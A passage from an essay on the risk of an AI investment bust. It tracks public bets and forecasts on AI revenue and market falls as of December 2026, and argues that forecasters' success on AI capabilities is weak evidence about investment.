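A month later Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed on a definition and on stakes of $5,000 against $25,000, which imply a chance of about 17%. Ellen would win if at least two of these things happened:

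- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Ellen had first suggested measuring investment, and the revenue tests were a compromise. They proved very hard to meet. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, so its revenue would have had to fall by almost 90% the next year. By early 2026, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, both labs had already earned more than their 2026 thresholds. Ellen could no longer win, and Abramovitch asked for payment.

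This was a clear loss, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a dip, because AI investment could have halved in 2026 without either lab's revenue falling near those levels.

In October 2025, Mowshowitz estimated a chance of about 25% that the Nasdaq would fall by 20% and stay down for six months "within the next few years". Mowshowitz also counted about five such falls in the wider market in the past 50 years. At that rate, the chance over any three years is 27%, so the forecast implies no added risk from AI. The table shows the status of this forecast and three others in early December 2026.

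| Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ellen: 70% chance of a fall in AI investment and shares lasting three months, by August 2029 | Open. Shares have fallen, but investment has not. |
| Ellen and Abramovitch: AI crash by the end of 2026, at odds implying 17% | Ellen has lost. |
| Mowshowitz: 25% chance of a 20% fall in the Nasdaq lasting six months | Open. The index is 12% below its record and would have to fall another 9% or so. |
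| Storm: the data center investment bubble "will pop" | Open, with no date given. |

None of these forecasts distinguishes a temporary dip from an AI winter. One that did might give the probability that the four hyperscalers will still be spending less in 2029 than in 2026 and the labs will employ fewer researchers.

### Why optimists' good record says little about a bust

Forecasters have done much more to predict AI progress, and most of them underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

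Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these found by its AI. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected a score of 32% on the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

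Revenue also beat most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion in July. But Todd's median forecast for frontier AI revenue was $225 billion. If Anthropic reaches $100 billion by the end of December and OpenAI stays at $50 billion, their combined $150 billion will be a third below Todd's forecast.

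These results are good evidence against critics who expected the technology to stall, but much weaker evidence about investment, because most of the questions concerned what AI could do. The results are also not independent, since a single period of fast progress made nearly all the optimistic answers correct. Forecasters also correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far, and some of the revenue needed to justify the spending would have to come from such effects.

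A boom also makes anyone who always predicts more growth look accurate, but two years without a bust are only weak evidence for the more optimistic forecast. If one forecaster puts the chance of a bust at 5% a year and another at 30%, someone who began by trusting them equally should give the first a 65% chance of being right after those two years.

Spending plans have grown along with the forecasts, so revenue can exceed outsiders' expectations and still disappoint the people who paid for the chips. Telecom companies similarly went bankrupt while internet use kept growing.

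Being slightly too optimistic is also more dangerous for a borrower than for a forecaster. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it generally took six to 18 months. That is an impressive record for predictions about a new technology, but a neocloud that had borrowed at 16% and needed the revenue in six months could go bankrupt if it came a year late.
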